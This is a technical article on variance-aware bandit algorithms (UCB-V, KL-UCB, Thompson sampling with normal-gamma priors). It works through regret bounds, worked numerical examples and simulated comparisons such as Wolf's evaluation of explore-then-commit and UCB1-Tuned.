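UCB-V rests on an inequality that Audibert and colleagues proved for the purpose. Take n independent rewards between 0 and b, with average X, measured variance V and true mean μ. For any x > 0, with probability at least 1 − 3e^(−x),

|X − μ| ≤ √(2Vx / n) + 3bx / n.

This is an empirical Bernstein inequality. The classical Bernstein inequality has the same two parts but uses the true variance σ², which the learner does not know. One can replace σ² with V by applying the classical inequality again, to the squared deviations of the rewards, to bound how far V can fall below σ². This increases the constant in the part that contains b. *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization* (2009) later improved the constants.

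Quadrupling n halves the variance term, √(2Vx / n), but divides the range term, 3bx / n, by four, so the variance term dominates once there is enough data. Early on, the range term keeps the learner from trusting a misleading variance estimate. If none of a headline's first ten visitors click, the inequality with x = 4.6 (about 97% confidence) still allows an error of 1.38, more than the whole range of the rewards. After 1,000 visitors and no clicks, it allows only 0.014.

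UCB-V turns the right-hand side into a bonus by setting x to ζ ln t:

average + √(2Vζ ln t / n) + 3cbζ ln t / n.

The parameter ζ controls the amount of exploration as a whole, and c controls the range term alone.

### One choice worked through

Suppose arms A and B from the table in the first section now have 1,000 pulls each. The steady arm, B, has an average of 0.50 and a measured variance of 0.01. The noisy arm, A, has an average of 0.48 and a measured variance of 0.25. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the round is t = 2,000, so ln t is about 7.6. The table below gives the scores, with ζ = c = 1 for UCB-V.

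| Rule | Kind | Steady arm | Noisy arm | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Mean-only | 0.500 | 0.480 | Steady |
| UCB1 | Count-based | 0.623 | 0.603 | Steady |
| UCB1-Tuned | Variance-aware | 0.532 | 0.524 | Steady |
| UCB1-Normal | Variance-aware | 0.535 | 0.654 | Noisy |
| UCB-V | Variance-aware | 0.535 | 0.564 | Noisy |

Both arms have been pulled equally often, so UCB1 gives them equal bonuses and chooses the same arm as greedy. UCB-V's range term adds 0.023 to each score, and its variance term adds 0.012 to the steady arm's score and 0.062 to the noisy arm's. UCB1-Tuned also measures the variance but stays with the steady arm. After 1,000 pulls, its allowance for error in the variance is about 0.12, much larger than the steady arm's measured variance of 0.01, so that arm gets a much larger bonus than its noise justifies.

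Choosing the noisy arm is sensible because it is still unclear which arm is better. The standard error is about 0.003 for the steady arm's average and 0.016 for the noisy arm's, so the difference of 0.02 between the averages is only about 1.2 times its standard error. If the errors are roughly Gaussian and the learner started with a flat prior, there is about an 11% chance that the noisy arm has the higher mean. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the noisy arm, and one more pull of it reduces the variance of the estimated difference about 25 times as much as one more pull of the steady arm.

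If the noisy arm's average remains at 0.48, its score falls to the steady arm's after about 1,000 more pulls, with an expected loss of about 20 in total reward. Whether those pulls are worthwhile depends on how many rounds are left. On the same assumptions, knowing for certain which arm is better would add about 0.0008 to the expected reward in each later round, so it would take roughly 24,000 further rounds to make up for that loss. The UCB-V bonus depends on the number of rounds already played, not on the number remaining. In a trial that ended at round 5,000, the greedy choice would have been better on average.

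### From the inequality to a regret bound

The proof for UCB-V follows the same plan as the one for UCB1. If the learner pulls a suboptimal arm in round t, then either the best arm's score is at most its true mean μ*, or the suboptimal arm's score is at least μ*.

The empirical Bernstein inequality bounds the probability that the best arm's score is below μ*. With c = 1, the bound in round t is roughly 3/t^ζ, apart from a logarithmic factor that covers all possible pull counts. If ζ > 1, the sum of these bounds over all rounds is finite, so underestimating the best arm causes only a bounded number of mistakes on average.

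For the suboptimal arm, the proof allows

8(σ²/Δ² + 2b/Δ) ζ ln T

pulls without further argument. After that many, the whole bonus is at most Δ/2, provided the measured variance is no more than bΔ/2 above the true variance. The arm's score can then exceed μ* only if its average is more than Δ/2 too high or its measured variance is more than bΔ/2 too high. The classical Bernstein inequality makes both errors exponentially unlikely in the number of pulls.

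Multiplying the pulls by Δ gives a regret of 8ζ(σ²/Δ + 2b) ln T. Audibert and colleagues set ζ to 1.2, which makes the constant 9.6, and the smaller terms bring it up to 10:

R(T) ≤ 10 Σ (σ²/Δ + 2b) ln T,

where the sum runs over the suboptimal arms, each with its own variance and gap. With Δ = 0.05, σ² = 0.01, b = 1 and T = 10,000, the UCB-V proof allows about 3,900 pulls of the inferior arm. The UCB1 proof allows about 29,500, which is more than the number of rounds.

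*Multi-Armed Bandits With Best-Action Queries* (Bacchiocchi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) builds on this guarantee. It studies a learner that may ask an oracle, in up to k rounds, which arm will pay most in that round. The learner uses its k questions in the first k rounds and then runs UCB-V. The argument relies on UCB-V having low regret in the remaining rounds when the arms have low variance. When the variance is high, the questions are worth more, because the arm that pays most in a given round is often not the one with the highest mean. For independent rewards and a fixed number of arms, the regret over T rounds is at most of order T/k or √(T − k), whichever is smaller, up to logarithmic factors.

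### Which guarantee is smaller

For one suboptimal arm, the bounds to compare are 8b²/Δ for UCB1 and 10(σ²/Δ + 2b) for UCB-V, each multiplied by ln T. With b = 1 they give:

| Gap Δ | Variance σ² | UCB1 | UCB-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 160 | 22 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 160 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 16 | 25 |

The UCB-V bound is smaller when Δ is below 0.4 − σ²/2, which ranges from 0.275 to 0.4 depending on the variance. When the gap is large, a learner needs few pulls to identify an inferior arm, and the UCB-V range term is still large after few pulls. At round 10,000, UCB-V with unit parameters gives an arm a larger bonus than UCB1 does for about its first 41 pulls if its measured variance is zero, and for about its first 166 if it is 0.25.

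These bounds are poor predictions of actual regret. With a gap of 0.05 and 10,000 rounds, regret cannot exceed 500, yet the UCB1 bound is about 1,470. The row with Δ = 0.05 and σ² = 0.25 is also suspicious, because UCB-V appears to do better there even though the arm is as noisy as UCB1 assumes. This is partly because later proofs are sharper. According to *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, a 2012 survey, a UCB rule with a smaller bonus has a leading constant that can come arbitrarily close to 1/2 instead of 8. For a gap of 0.05, that reduces the figure from 160 to about 10, which is below every UCB-V figure in the table. Comparing upper bounds of unequal sharpness therefore doesn't show which rule has lower regret.

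Fan, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Allocation Stability and Wald Inference under Variance-Aware UCB*, avoid this difficulty by working out what each rule's regret approaches as T grows. They consider two arms with rewards between 0 and 1 and write C for ρ ln T, where ρ is a constant above 1. Their count-based rule has a bonus of √(C/(2n)). Their variance-aware rule has a bonus equal to the larger of S√(C/n) and C/n, where S is the measured standard deviation.

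In the long run the best arm has nearly all the pulls and a negligible bonus, so the learner returns to the inferior arm only while that arm's bonus exceeds the gap. Setting each bonus equal to Δ gives the number of pulls:

- count-based: C/(2Δ²)
- variance-aware: C · max(σ²/Δ², 1/Δ)

The variance-aware regret is therefore 2·max(σ², Δ) times the count-based regret. With Δ = 0.05 and σ² = 0.01, this ratio is 0.1. With Δ = 0.5, the two regrets are equal whatever the variance, and with Δ = 0.8, the variance-aware regret is 1.6 times the count-based regret.

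This ratio still depends on the scaling of the two bonuses. For an arm with the maximum variance of 0.25 and a small gap, it is 0.5, even though the count-based rule already allows for that variance and the estimate adds no information. The ratio falls below 1 because the variance-based bonus S√(C/n) equals √(C/(4n)), which is smaller than the count-based bonus √(C/(2n)). This factor is too small to explain the tenfold reduction in the low-variance example. *Exploration-exploitation tradeoff using variance estimates in multi-armed bandits* (Audibert, Munos and Szepesvari, 2009) concludes that measuring variance is a major advantage when the suboptimal arms have low variance, and the tenfold reduction supports that conclusion.

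### The range term and parameters that are too small

Like the constant term in the lower bound for rewards between 0 and 1, the term 2b in the UCB-V bound remains even when an arm's variance is zero. The factor 2 could be smaller, but no rule given only the range of the rewards in advance can remove the term. Suppose an arm has given 0 on every pull so far, and the best arm has a mean of 0.05. The first arm's measured variance is zero, but its mean would also be 0.05 if it gave 1 in one pull out of twenty and 0 otherwise. Such an arm gives n zeros in a row with probability 0.95ⁿ. For T = 10,000, lowering this probability to 1/T takes about 180 pulls, which add about 9 to the regret if the arm always gives 0. In general, ruling out this possibility takes about (b/Δ) ln T pulls and adds about b ln T to the regret.

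UCB-V therefore reduces the regret bound's dependence on the range from b² to b. If the designer of the low-variance example guesses b = 10 instead of 1, the multiplier of ln T rises from 160 to 16,000 in the UCB1 bound, and still rises from 22 to 202 in the UCB-V bound.

The standard parameter values are cautious, but Audibert and colleagues prove two limits on how far they can be reduced. If ζ is below 1, UCB-V's regret grows as a power of T for some reward distributions, whatever the value of c. In the proof above, the probabilities of underestimating the best arm would no longer have a finite sum. The same kind of failure occurs for some distributions if cζ is below 1/6, whatever the value of ζ.

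Without the range term, the learner can permanently abandon the best arm after a single pull. Suppose the best arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, while the other arm always gives 0.5. In one run out of ten, the best arm gives 0 on its first pull. Its average and measured variance are then both zero, so its score stays at 0 and the learner never tries it again. The greedy rule can lock in the same way, but here the cause is a variance estimate based on a single observation. With c = 1 and ζ = 1, the range term would be 3 ln t, and the learner would return to the arm almost immediately.

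Audibert and colleagues describe ζ = 1 and c = 1/6 as natural values and advise against lower ones. In the worked example, these values give the noisy arm a score of 0.545 and the other arm 0.516, so the learner still picks the noisy arm. Even with cautious parameters, UCB-V's regret can be far above its average in a few runs, as can UCB1's.

### KL-UCB and rewards of 0 or 1

When every reward is 0 or 1, an arm with mean p has variance p(1 − p), so an estimate of the mean also gives an estimate of the variance. KL-UCB uses this relationship, but UCB1 does not. *The KL-UCB Algorithm for Bounded Stochastic Bandits and Beyond* (Garivier and Cappé, 2011) analyses KL-UCB for bounded rewards.

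The score of an arm with average p after n pulls is the largest value q for which

n · kl(p, q) ≤ ln t,

apart from a small correction that some versions add to ln t. Here kl(p, q) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between 0-1 rewards with means p and q. The score is therefore the highest mean that the data have not yet made implausible. When q is close to p, the divergence is about (q − p)² / (2p(1 − p)), and solving for q gives a bonus of about √(2p(1 − p) ln t / n). This is the variance term of UCB-V with p(1 − p) in place of V.

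*Kullback-Leibler upper confidence bounds for optimal sequential allocation* (2012) shows that replacing kl(p, q) with the quadratic 2(q − p)² turns KL-UCB into an ordinary count-based UCB rule. The quadratic is the divergence between two Gaussian distributions with variance 1/4, so ordinary UCB treats every arm as if it had the largest possible variance. KL-UCB's guarantee is at least as good as ordinary UCB's because the true divergence is never smaller than the quadratic.

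The difference is greatest for rare rewards. For example, in round 2,000, a headline with a click rate of 2% after 1,000 views scores 0.143 under UCB1, 0.060 under UCB-V with unit parameters and 0.042 under KL-UCB. UCB-V gives a higher score than KL-UCB because it allows for unseen rewards between 0 and 1 and for error in the variance estimate, whereas the KL-UCB formula uses the fact that every reward is either 0 or 1. Garivier and Cappé prove that KL-UCB reaches the Lai-Robbins lower bound for such rewards.

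KL-UCB is a count-based rule because it uses only the average reward and the number of pulls. It adapts to the variance only as far as the variance can be inferred from the mean. In the worked example, it picks the steady arm, scoring it at 0.561 and the noisy arm at 0.542. The steady arm scores higher because its average of 0.50 would imply a variance of 0.25 if the rewards were 0 or 1, although its actual variance is 0.01. A variant called empirical KL-UCB can detect this low variance because it uses all the observed rewards, not just their average.

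### Efficient-UCBV and UCB-min

UCB1 and UCB-V both have worst-case guarantees of order √(KT ln T) for K arms, slightly above the best possible √(KT). Mukherjee, Naveen and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient-UCBV*, set out to remove the logarithm while still using measured variances. Their learner pulls the arm with the highest upper bound and permanently drops any arm whose upper bound falls below another arm's lower bound. The bonus is

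√( (V + 2) · L / (8n) ),

where L is a logarithmic factor that depends on the horizon, the number of arms and the stage of the run. They state a worst-case regret of order √(KT) when T is at least K^2.4, and a gap-dependent regret of order Kσ² ln(TΔ²/K) / Δ, where σ² is the largest variance among the arms and Δ the smallest gap.

The evidence that this rule adapts to variance is weak. For rewards between 0 and 1, V is at most 0.25, so V + 2 lies between 2 and 2.25, and the noisiest possible arm gets a bonus only 6% larger than an arm with no noise. The proof also replaces 4σ² + 4 with 20σ², which is valid only if σ² is at least 1/4, its maximum. Without that step, the leading term does not shrink in proportion to the variance. A gap-dependent bound proportional to σ² would also contradict the argument about the arm whose reward is always 0, since it would remove the logarithmic regret from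 checking such an arm. The worst-case rate of √(KT) does not need the step, because it already assumes maximum variance. Efficient-UCBV is better understood as a count-based elimination rule with a slight adjustment for variance.

UCB-min addresses the other weakness of UCB-V, its large bonus for arms with few pulls. In each round, the learner computes the UCB1 and UCB-V bonuses for every arm and uses the smaller one. Adding either bonus to an arm's estimated mean gives an upper confidence bound on its true mean. The smaller of these two bounds is also an upper confidence bound, though it has a slightly higher chance of falling below the true mean. The learner typically uses the UCB1 bonus for an arm at first and switches to the UCB-V bonus once it has enough data to estimate the arm's variance well.

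Izri and colleagues prove that the regret bound for each arm is then the smaller of the UCB1 and UCB-V bounds, up to a constant. The proof requires an exploration multiplier of at least 4 in the UCB-V bonus, instead of the usual 1.2. For 1.2, which they use in their experiments, they prove only that the regret is at most a constant times the sum of the two bounds. Both bonuses still contain b.

### Why a noisier best arm can lower regret

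When the gap is fixed and the horizon is long, the best arm's variance does not affect the leading term of UCB-V's regret, so the limits above contain only the inferior arm's variance. The best arm's variance matters when the gap is so small that the learner never fully distinguishes the arms within the horizon. Such problems determine the worst-case regret.

For two arms, write σ₁ for the standard deviation of the best arm and σ₂ for that of the inferior one. Earlier variance-aware guarantees were of order σ₂√T. Han and Xu (2024), in *On the Precise Asymptotics and Refined Regret of the Variance-Aware UCB Algorithm*, proved that the regret of a version of UCB-V is at most of order

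(σ₂² / max(σ₁, σ₂)) · √T,

up to logarithmic factors. Fan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Asymptotics and Refined Regret of Variance-Aware UCB*, added a matching lower bound, so the rate is optimal. If the best arm is no noisier than the inferior one, the formula reduces to the earlier σ₂√T. If it is noisier, the regret falls as σ₁ rises. With T = 10,000 and σ₂ = 0.1, the formula gives 10 when σ₁ is 0.1 and 2 when σ₁ is 0.5, before constants and logarithms.

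A short calculation shows where the formula comes from. Pulling an arm lowers its bonus, so a learner that always picks the highest score keeps the two scores nearly equal. Ignoring the range term and the errors in the averages, and writing n₁ and n₂ for the pull counts, this means

σ₂√(C/n₂) ≈ Δ + σ₁√(C/n₁).

Since n₁ cannot exceed T, the right-hand side is at least Δ + σ₁√(C/T), so the inferior arm gets at most about Cσ₂² / (Δ + σ₁√(C/T))² pulls. Multiplying by Δ bounds the regret, and this bound is largest at Δ = σ₁√(C/T), where it equals (σ₂²/(4σ₁)) · √(CT). A noisier best arm keeps a larger bonus, so it gets more of the pulls. When the gap is close to zero, the arms share the rounds in proportion to their variances. With σ₁ = 0.5 and σ₂ = 0.1, the best arm gets about 96% of the rounds, compared with half under a count-based learner.

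Pulling the best arm adds no regret, so neither does exploring it more because it is noisy. But the learner cannot know in advance that the noisy arm is the better one. If the two arms' means were swapped, the formula would give 50 instead of 2. UCB-V's extra exploration of noisy arms lowers regret when the noisy arm is best and raises it when the noisy arm is slightly inferior. For K arms, Izri and colleagues quote a version of the bound in which the factor multiplying √(T ln T) is, up to constants, the smaller of √S and S/σ₁, where S is the sum of the suboptimal arms' variances.

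In the unfavorable case, UCB-V can do worse than a count-based rule. In *Allocation Stability*, Fan and colleagues examine a best arm with almost no noise beside a noisy arm whose gap is close to σ₂√(C/T). The noisy arm's bonus is then at least about as large as the gap throughout the run, while the best arm's bonus soon becomes negligible. In the limit of long horizons, UCB-V gives nearly all its pulls to the noisy arm, while the count-based rule gives that arm between 28% and 50% of its pulls, depending on σ₂. UCB-V therefore has between 2 and about 3.6 times the regret of the count-based rule. Close to this gap, the number of times UCB-V pulls the best arm can also vary widely from run to run.

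## Thompson sampling when the variance is unknown

In the worked choice between a steady and a noisy arm, a UCB-V learner picks the noisy arm in every round until that arm's bonus has shrunk. Thompson sampling responds to the same uncertainty by randomizing. It draws a mean for each arm from its posterior and pulls the arm with the highest draw, so the probability of pulling an arm equals the posterior probability that the arm is the best.

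If rewards are Gaussian with a known variance σ², the learner can describe its beliefs about an arm's mean by a Gaussian distribution. Starting from a prior with mean m₀ and variance s₀², n rewards with average X change the belief to one with

variance = 1 / (1/s₀² + n/σ²)

mean = variance · (m₀/s₀² + nX/σ²).

With a very wide prior, these are σ²/n and X. In the worked choice, the noisy arm had about an 11% chance of having the higher mean, so Thompson sampling with known variances picks it in about 11% of rounds. A learner that assumed a variance of 0.25 for both arms would pick the noisy arm in about 19% of rounds, because it would overstate the uncertainty about the steady arm. The second learner follows a count-based rule, which uses each arm's average and number of pulls but not its variance.

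### Assuming the wrong variance

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Selection of Online Algorithms with Simulator Ensembles*, work out what a wrong assumption costs. They consider two Gaussian arms with the same variance σ² and a Thompson sampling learner with a flat prior that assumes the variance is θ. For comparison, they analyse a UCB learner with a bonus of √(2θ ln t / n). Both rules are count-based, and their regret grows in the same way:

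- If θ is below σ², regret grows roughly as T^(1 − θ/σ²).
- If θ is at least σ², regret approaches (2θ/Δ) ln T.

A short calculation explains the first case. Suppose the best arm's first reward is d below the other arm's mean. The UCB learner returns to the best arm when that arm's bonus reaches d, at about round e^(d²/(2θ)). The Thompson sampling learner returns when a random draw makes up the difference, which happens with probability roughly e^(−d²/(2θ)) in each round, so its average wait is about as long. For the wait to last the whole run, d must be about √(2θ ln T). A reward that low has a probability of roughly T^(−θ/σ²) and adds about ΔT to the regret.

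Ignoring constants, the growth factor at T = 10,000 is 100 if the algorithm assumes half the true variance and 1,000 if it assumes a quarter. Assuming four times the true variance only multiplies the logarithmic regret by four. Guo and colleagues ran a simulation with a gap of 1, a standard deviation of 3 and 5,000 rounds, and regret also rose much more steeply as θ fell below its best value than as it went above it.

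Thompson sampling therefore gives no extra protection against a variance set too low. Unlike a fixed bonus, it spreads its pulls of a doubtful arm randomly over many rounds. When arms differ in noise, a single θ must be large enough for the noisiest arm, because that arm might be the best. The learner then wastes pulls on inferior arms with little noise. Learning each arm's variance could avoid this.

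### The normal-gamma belief and its two draws

A learner that knows neither the mean nor the variance needs a joint belief about both. The usual choice for Gaussian rewards is the normal-gamma distribution, which is written in terms of the precision λ = 1/σ². The precision follows a gamma distribution with shape α and rate β. Given λ, the mean follows a Gaussian distribution with mean m and variance 1/(κλ). The parameter κ gives the strength of the belief about the mean as an equivalent number of observed rewards. The expected reward variance is β/(α − 1) when α is above 1.

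After one reward x, the new parameters are

- m′ = (κm + x)/(κ + 1)
- κ′ = κ + 1
- α′ = α + 1/2
- β′ = β + κ(x − m)² / (2(κ + 1)).

The table shows the update for three possible rewards.

| Belief | m | κ | α | β | Expected reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reward | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After a reward of 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| After a reward of 0.9 | 0.7 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
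| After a reward of 2.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.83 |

A reward close to m lowers the expected variance, and a very distant one raises it.

The learner makes two draws for each arm, as in VarTS, the variance-adaptive rule from *Only Pay for What Is Uncertain*. Suppose the last reward was 0.9. The learner first draws a precision, the inverse of the reward variance, from the gamma distribution with shape 2.5 and rate 0.29. If the precision is 8, the reward variance is 0.125, and the learner draws the mean from a Gaussian centered at 0.7 with variance 0.125/2, or a standard deviation of 0.25. If the precision is 2, that standard deviation is 0.5. After drawing a mean for every arm, the learner pulls the arm with the highest one.

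The drawn variance affects only the spread of the second draw, so a large value makes both unusually low and unusually high means more likely. The mean produced by the two draws follows a Student t distribution with 2α degrees of freedom. Its tails are heavier than a Gaussian's, so the learner explores more while it has few rewards from which to estimate the variance.

### What not knowing the variance costs

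The Lai-Robbins bound for Gaussian arms with known variance is (2σ²/Δ) ln T for each suboptimal arm. Apostolos Burnetas and Michael Katehakis extended the theory in 1996 to distributions with several unknown parameters. For Gaussian arms whose means and variances are both unknown, Cowan, Honda and Katehakis (2015), in *Normal Bandits of Unknown Means and Variances*, state the resulting lower bound as

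2Δ ln T / ln(1 + Δ²/σ²)

for each suboptimal arm, where σ² is that arm's own variance.

This bound is higher because the learner has more possibilities to rule out. If the variance is known, it only has to rule out a mean as high as μ*. When the variance is unknown, the arm might have that mean and also a larger variance than its rewards suggest, in which case the low rewards so far were bad luck. The alternative hardest to rule out has mean μ* and variance σ² + Δ². Its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution is ½ ln(1 + Δ²/σ²), which is smaller than the Δ²/(2σ²) for a known variance.

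With Δ = 0.1 and T = 10,000, the two formulas give these numbers of pulls:

| Standard deviation σ | Variance known | Variance unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 460 | 470 |
| 0.1 | 18 | 27 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 4 |

Not knowing the variance barely increases the number of pulls needed when the noise is large compared with the gap between the means. The learner needs hundreds of pulls to compare the means anyway, and it can use the same pulls to estimate the variance. For an arm with very little noise, the relative increase is large, but the absolute number of pulls is small.

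An optimistic rule can reach this bound. Cowan and colleagues prove it for a rule that gives each arm a bonus of

S√(t^(2/(n−2)) − 1),

where S is the measured standard deviation. At round 10,000 and after 100 pulls, the bonus is 0.45S, close to the 0.43σ that a learner would use if it knew σ. After five pulls, it is 21.5S instead of 1.9σ, which allows for how badly five rewards can misjudge the noise.

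### Priors that make the learner too sure

Thompson sampling reached the bound first, but only with some priors. *Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Gaussian Bandits Depends on Priors* (Honda and Takemura, 2013) studied priors that are flat in the mean and proportional to 1/σᵏ in the standard deviation. A larger k puts more weight on small variances. The reference prior and the Jeffreys prior are standard defaults when there is no prior information.

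| Prior | k | Initial pulls per arm | Reaches the lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over σ² | −1 | 5 | Yes |
| Uniform over σ | 0 | 4 | Yes |
| Reference | 1 | 3 | No |
| Jeffreys | 2 | 2 | No |

All priors with k below 1 reach the lower bound. With the Jeffreys prior, expected regret grows at least as a power of T. For the reference prior, Honda and Takemura prove only that regret is at least a constant times ln T, where the constant does not depend on the inferior arm's noise. The lower bound approaches zero as that noise vanishes, so the reference prior must fail to reach it when the noise is small enough. They prove both failures in a setting that favors the learner, with two arms and full information about the inferior one.

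Suppose the best arm has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the other arm's mean is known to be 0.4. A learner using the Jeffreys prior pulls the best arm twice and gets 0.20 and 0.21. Because these rewards are so similar, it estimates a tiny variance, and its draws for the best arm exceed 0.4 with a probability of only about 0.00016 in each round. It therefore takes about 6,100 rounds on average to try the arm again, which adds about 610 to its regret. If the two rewards had been 0.00 and 0.41, which have the same average, the probability would have been about 16% and the average wait about six rounds.

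Expected regret depends on how quickly such coincidences become rarer as the regret they cause grows. The probability that the first n rewards all lie within a small distance ε of each other is proportional to εⁿ⁻¹. If their average is too low, the wait that follows is proportional to 1/εⁿ⁺ᵏ⁻². The product of this probability and this wait is proportional to ε¹⁻ᵏ. For k below 1, closer coincidences contribute less and less to expected regret. For k = 1, each halving of ε contributes about the same amount, and the total is a multiple of ln T because no wait can exceed T rounds. For k above 1, the closest coincidences contribute the most. With the Jeffreys prior and two initial pulls, regret grows at least as fast as √T.

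With the failing priors, the learner performs well except in a small fraction of runs, where its regret is enormous, so a comparison based on typical runs could easily miss the problem. Honda and Takemura do not conclude that these priors are useless.

A uniform prior is not a complete solution, because a prior that is uniform over one quantity is not uniform over another. Lee, Chiang and Sugiyama (2023), in *The Choice of Noninformative Priors for Thompson Sampling in Multiparameter Bandit Models*, point out that a prior uniform over 1/σ is the prior with k = 2, which fails. They propose changing the draws instead of the prior. If the sum of squared deviations of an arm's rewards from their average is below 1, the learner replaces it with 1 before drawing. With this change, the reference and Jeffreys priors also reach the lower bound. In the example, the probability of a draw above 0.4 rises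 from 0.00016 to about 0.37.

The floor worsens performance at ordinary horizons because its effect depends on the units of reward. For an arm with a standard deviation of 0.1, the sum of squared deviations reaches 1 only after about 100 pulls. Until then, the learner overestimates the arm's noise, although the lower bound at 10,000 rounds corresponds to only 27 pulls. Rescaling the rewards before setting the floor would help, but the designer would need some idea of the noise level.

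### Informative priors and Bayesian regret

VarTS has a similar safeguard because its normal-gamma prior has a positive β. Since β never decreases, a few identical rewards cannot make the belief arbitrarily narrow. With the prior from the update table, a draw would still have about a 30% chance of exceeding 0.4 after the two rewards of 0.20 and 0.21.

The analysis in *Only Pay for What Is Uncertain* assumes that rewards are Gaussian, that each arm's variance stays constant over time, and that the true means and variances come from the same prior that the learner uses. It bounds the Bayesian regret, which is the expected regret averaged over problems drawn from this prior. Apart from constants and smaller terms, the bound is

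√( T ln T · Σ v ln(1 + T/κ) ),

where the sum runs over all arms, v = β/(α − 1) is an arm's expected reward variance under the prior, and κ is the prior value. The bound falls when the learner expects less noise or starts with better knowledge of the means. If the prior also pins down the variances, the leading term is about 1.6 times the corresponding term for known variances.

A Bayesian regret bound limits the average regret over a population of problems, provided that the prior describes that population, but regret on a particular problem can still be high. If regret were 10 on 99% of problems and 5,000 on the remaining 1%, Bayesian regret would be only about 60. The bound gives no guarantee for a learner whose prior is wrong. The results on the lower bound, by contrast, hold for every fixed set of Gaussian arms with a unique best arm, but they describe long horizons and don't account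 for the benefit of good prior information.

The experiments test VarTS on ten arms over 2,000 rounds, averaged over 1,000 runs. Three baselines are count-based and do not measure variance: UCB1, Thompson sampling with an assumed variance of 1, and Thompson sampling for rewards of 0 or 1. The last of these still infers an arm's variance from its average, as KL-UCB does, so its draws spread less when the average is near 0 or 1. These two Thompson sampling rules use random draws in only a tenth of rounds and otherwise use the mean of their beliefs. The variance-aware baselines are UCB1-Tuned, UCB-V, Honda and Takemura's rule, and a Thompson sampling rule developed for mean-variance objectives, and no baseline uses the mean alone.

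- With rewards of 0 or 1, VarTS and the Thompson sampling rule designed for such rewards had the lowest regret.
- With beta-distributed rewards between 0 and 1, whose variances were roughly ten times lower, VarTS did better than that rule.
- With Gaussian rewards, UCB1-Tuned had the lowest regret and VarTS was close behind. Every other rule had at least 50% more regret.

With 32 arms, VarTS had at most a third of any baseline's regret for rewards of 0 or 1, a fifth for beta rewards and half for Gaussian rewards. *Only Pay* attributes these advantages to both variance adaptation and prior knowledge, but the experiments do not separate the two. VarTS received the true prior in the Gaussian test and an estimate of it in the others. With ten arms, the prior means rose evenly from 1/11 to 10/11, so the prior indicated which arms were likely to be best, and the baselines did not have this information.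 Testing Thompson sampling with the same prior on the means but a fixed variance would have shown how much VarTS gains from learning the variances.

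## Simulated comparisons on the same problems

A fair comparison gives every learner the same arms and the same prior information. Wolf (2025) compared eight rules this way in *A Framework for Fair Evaluation of Variance-Aware Bandit Algorithms*, using three two-armed problems with rewards of 0 or 1. Each run lasted a million rounds, and Wolf averaged the regret over 100 runs. Wolf tested the two mean-only rules, explore-then-commit and epsilon-greedy, at five settings each and the other six rules at one setting each.

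The table gives the average regret for five of the rules, using the best setting that Wolf reports for each mean-only rule. The column headings are the arms' mean rewards.

| Rule | Kind | 0.8 and 0.9 | 0.895 and 0.9 | 0.89 and 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore-then-commit | Mean-only | 10 (m = 100) | 151 (m = 10,000) | 171 (m = 10,000) |
| Epsilon-greedy | Mean-only | 423 (ε = 0.005) | 362 (ε = 0.05) | 302 (ε = 0.05) |
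| UCB1 | Count-based | 238 | 1,127 | 1,173 |
| UCB1-Tuned | Variance-aware | 31 | 212 | 226 |
| UCB-V | Variance-aware | 110 | 347 | 368 |

For scale, a learner that picked arms at random would have a regret of 50,000 in the first problem and 2,500 in the other two.

Explore-then-commit has the lowest average regret in every column, but only when m, the number of trials per arm, suits the problem. In the first problem, raising m from 100 to 10,000 raises the regret from 10 to 1,000. In the third, the regret is 2,150 with 10 trials per arm and 500 with 100,000. Fan (2026), in *A Mechanism-Level Comparison of ETC, UCB, and Thompson Sampling Under Finite-Horizon Constraints*, also found explore-then-commit highly sensitive to the length of its exploration phase.

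Epsilon-greedy also needs tuning. With ε = 0.005, a learner makes only about 2,500 random pulls of each arm in a million rounds. In the second problem, the standard error of the best arm's average after 2,500 pulls is 0.006, larger than the gap of 0.005. The regret with ε = 0.005 is 1,429, about four times the regret with ε = 0.05.

UCB1-Tuned has nothing to tune, and its regret is between a fifth and an eighth of UCB1's.

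### A few bad runs

In the second problem, explore-then-commit's 10,000 trials of the worse arm account for 50 of its average regret. The other 101 must come from the remaining 980,000 rounds. Pulling the worse arm in all of those rounds adds 4,900 to a run's regret, so two such runs in 100 would add 98 to the average.

The spread of total reward fits this account. A learner that always pulled the best arm would have a reward variance of 90,000, and two bad runs in 100 would raise it to about 560,000. Wolf reports 511,000 for explore-then-commit and 87,000 for UCB1-Tuned. Explore-then-commit therefore has a regret of about 50 in a typical run, a quarter of UCB1-Tuned's average, but nearly 5,000 in an occasional run. These few runs give its average a standard error of about 65, roughly the size of its lead over UCB1-Tuned, so another 100 runs could easily reverse the order of the two rules.

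The textbook rule should also have produced far more than two bad runs. After 10,000 pulls of each arm, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 0.0043, so the wrong arm is ahead about 12% of the time, and expected regret would be about 650, not 151.

The likely explanation is that Wolf's version keeps updating the averages after the exploration phase and switches arms when the other arm's average becomes higher, which makes it a greedy rule with a long warm-up. On the first problem with m = 100, exploration adds exactly 10 to the regret, and Wolf reports an average regret of 10.10. The extra 0.10 corresponds to about 100 further pulls of the worse arm across all 100 runs. If learners committed permanently, a single wrong commitment would add almost a million pulls of the worse arm, and if every commitment were right, there would be no extra pulls.

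This detail determines which rule ranks first. A learner that actually committed after 100 trials per arm would choose the wrong arm in about 2.3% of runs of the first problem, adding nearly 100,000 to its regret each time. Its expected regret would be about 2,300, almost ten times UCB1's. Even with the best possible m, textbook explore-then-commit would have an expected regret of about 43, 243 and 250 in the three problems, slightly more than Wolf's averages for UCB1-Tuned.

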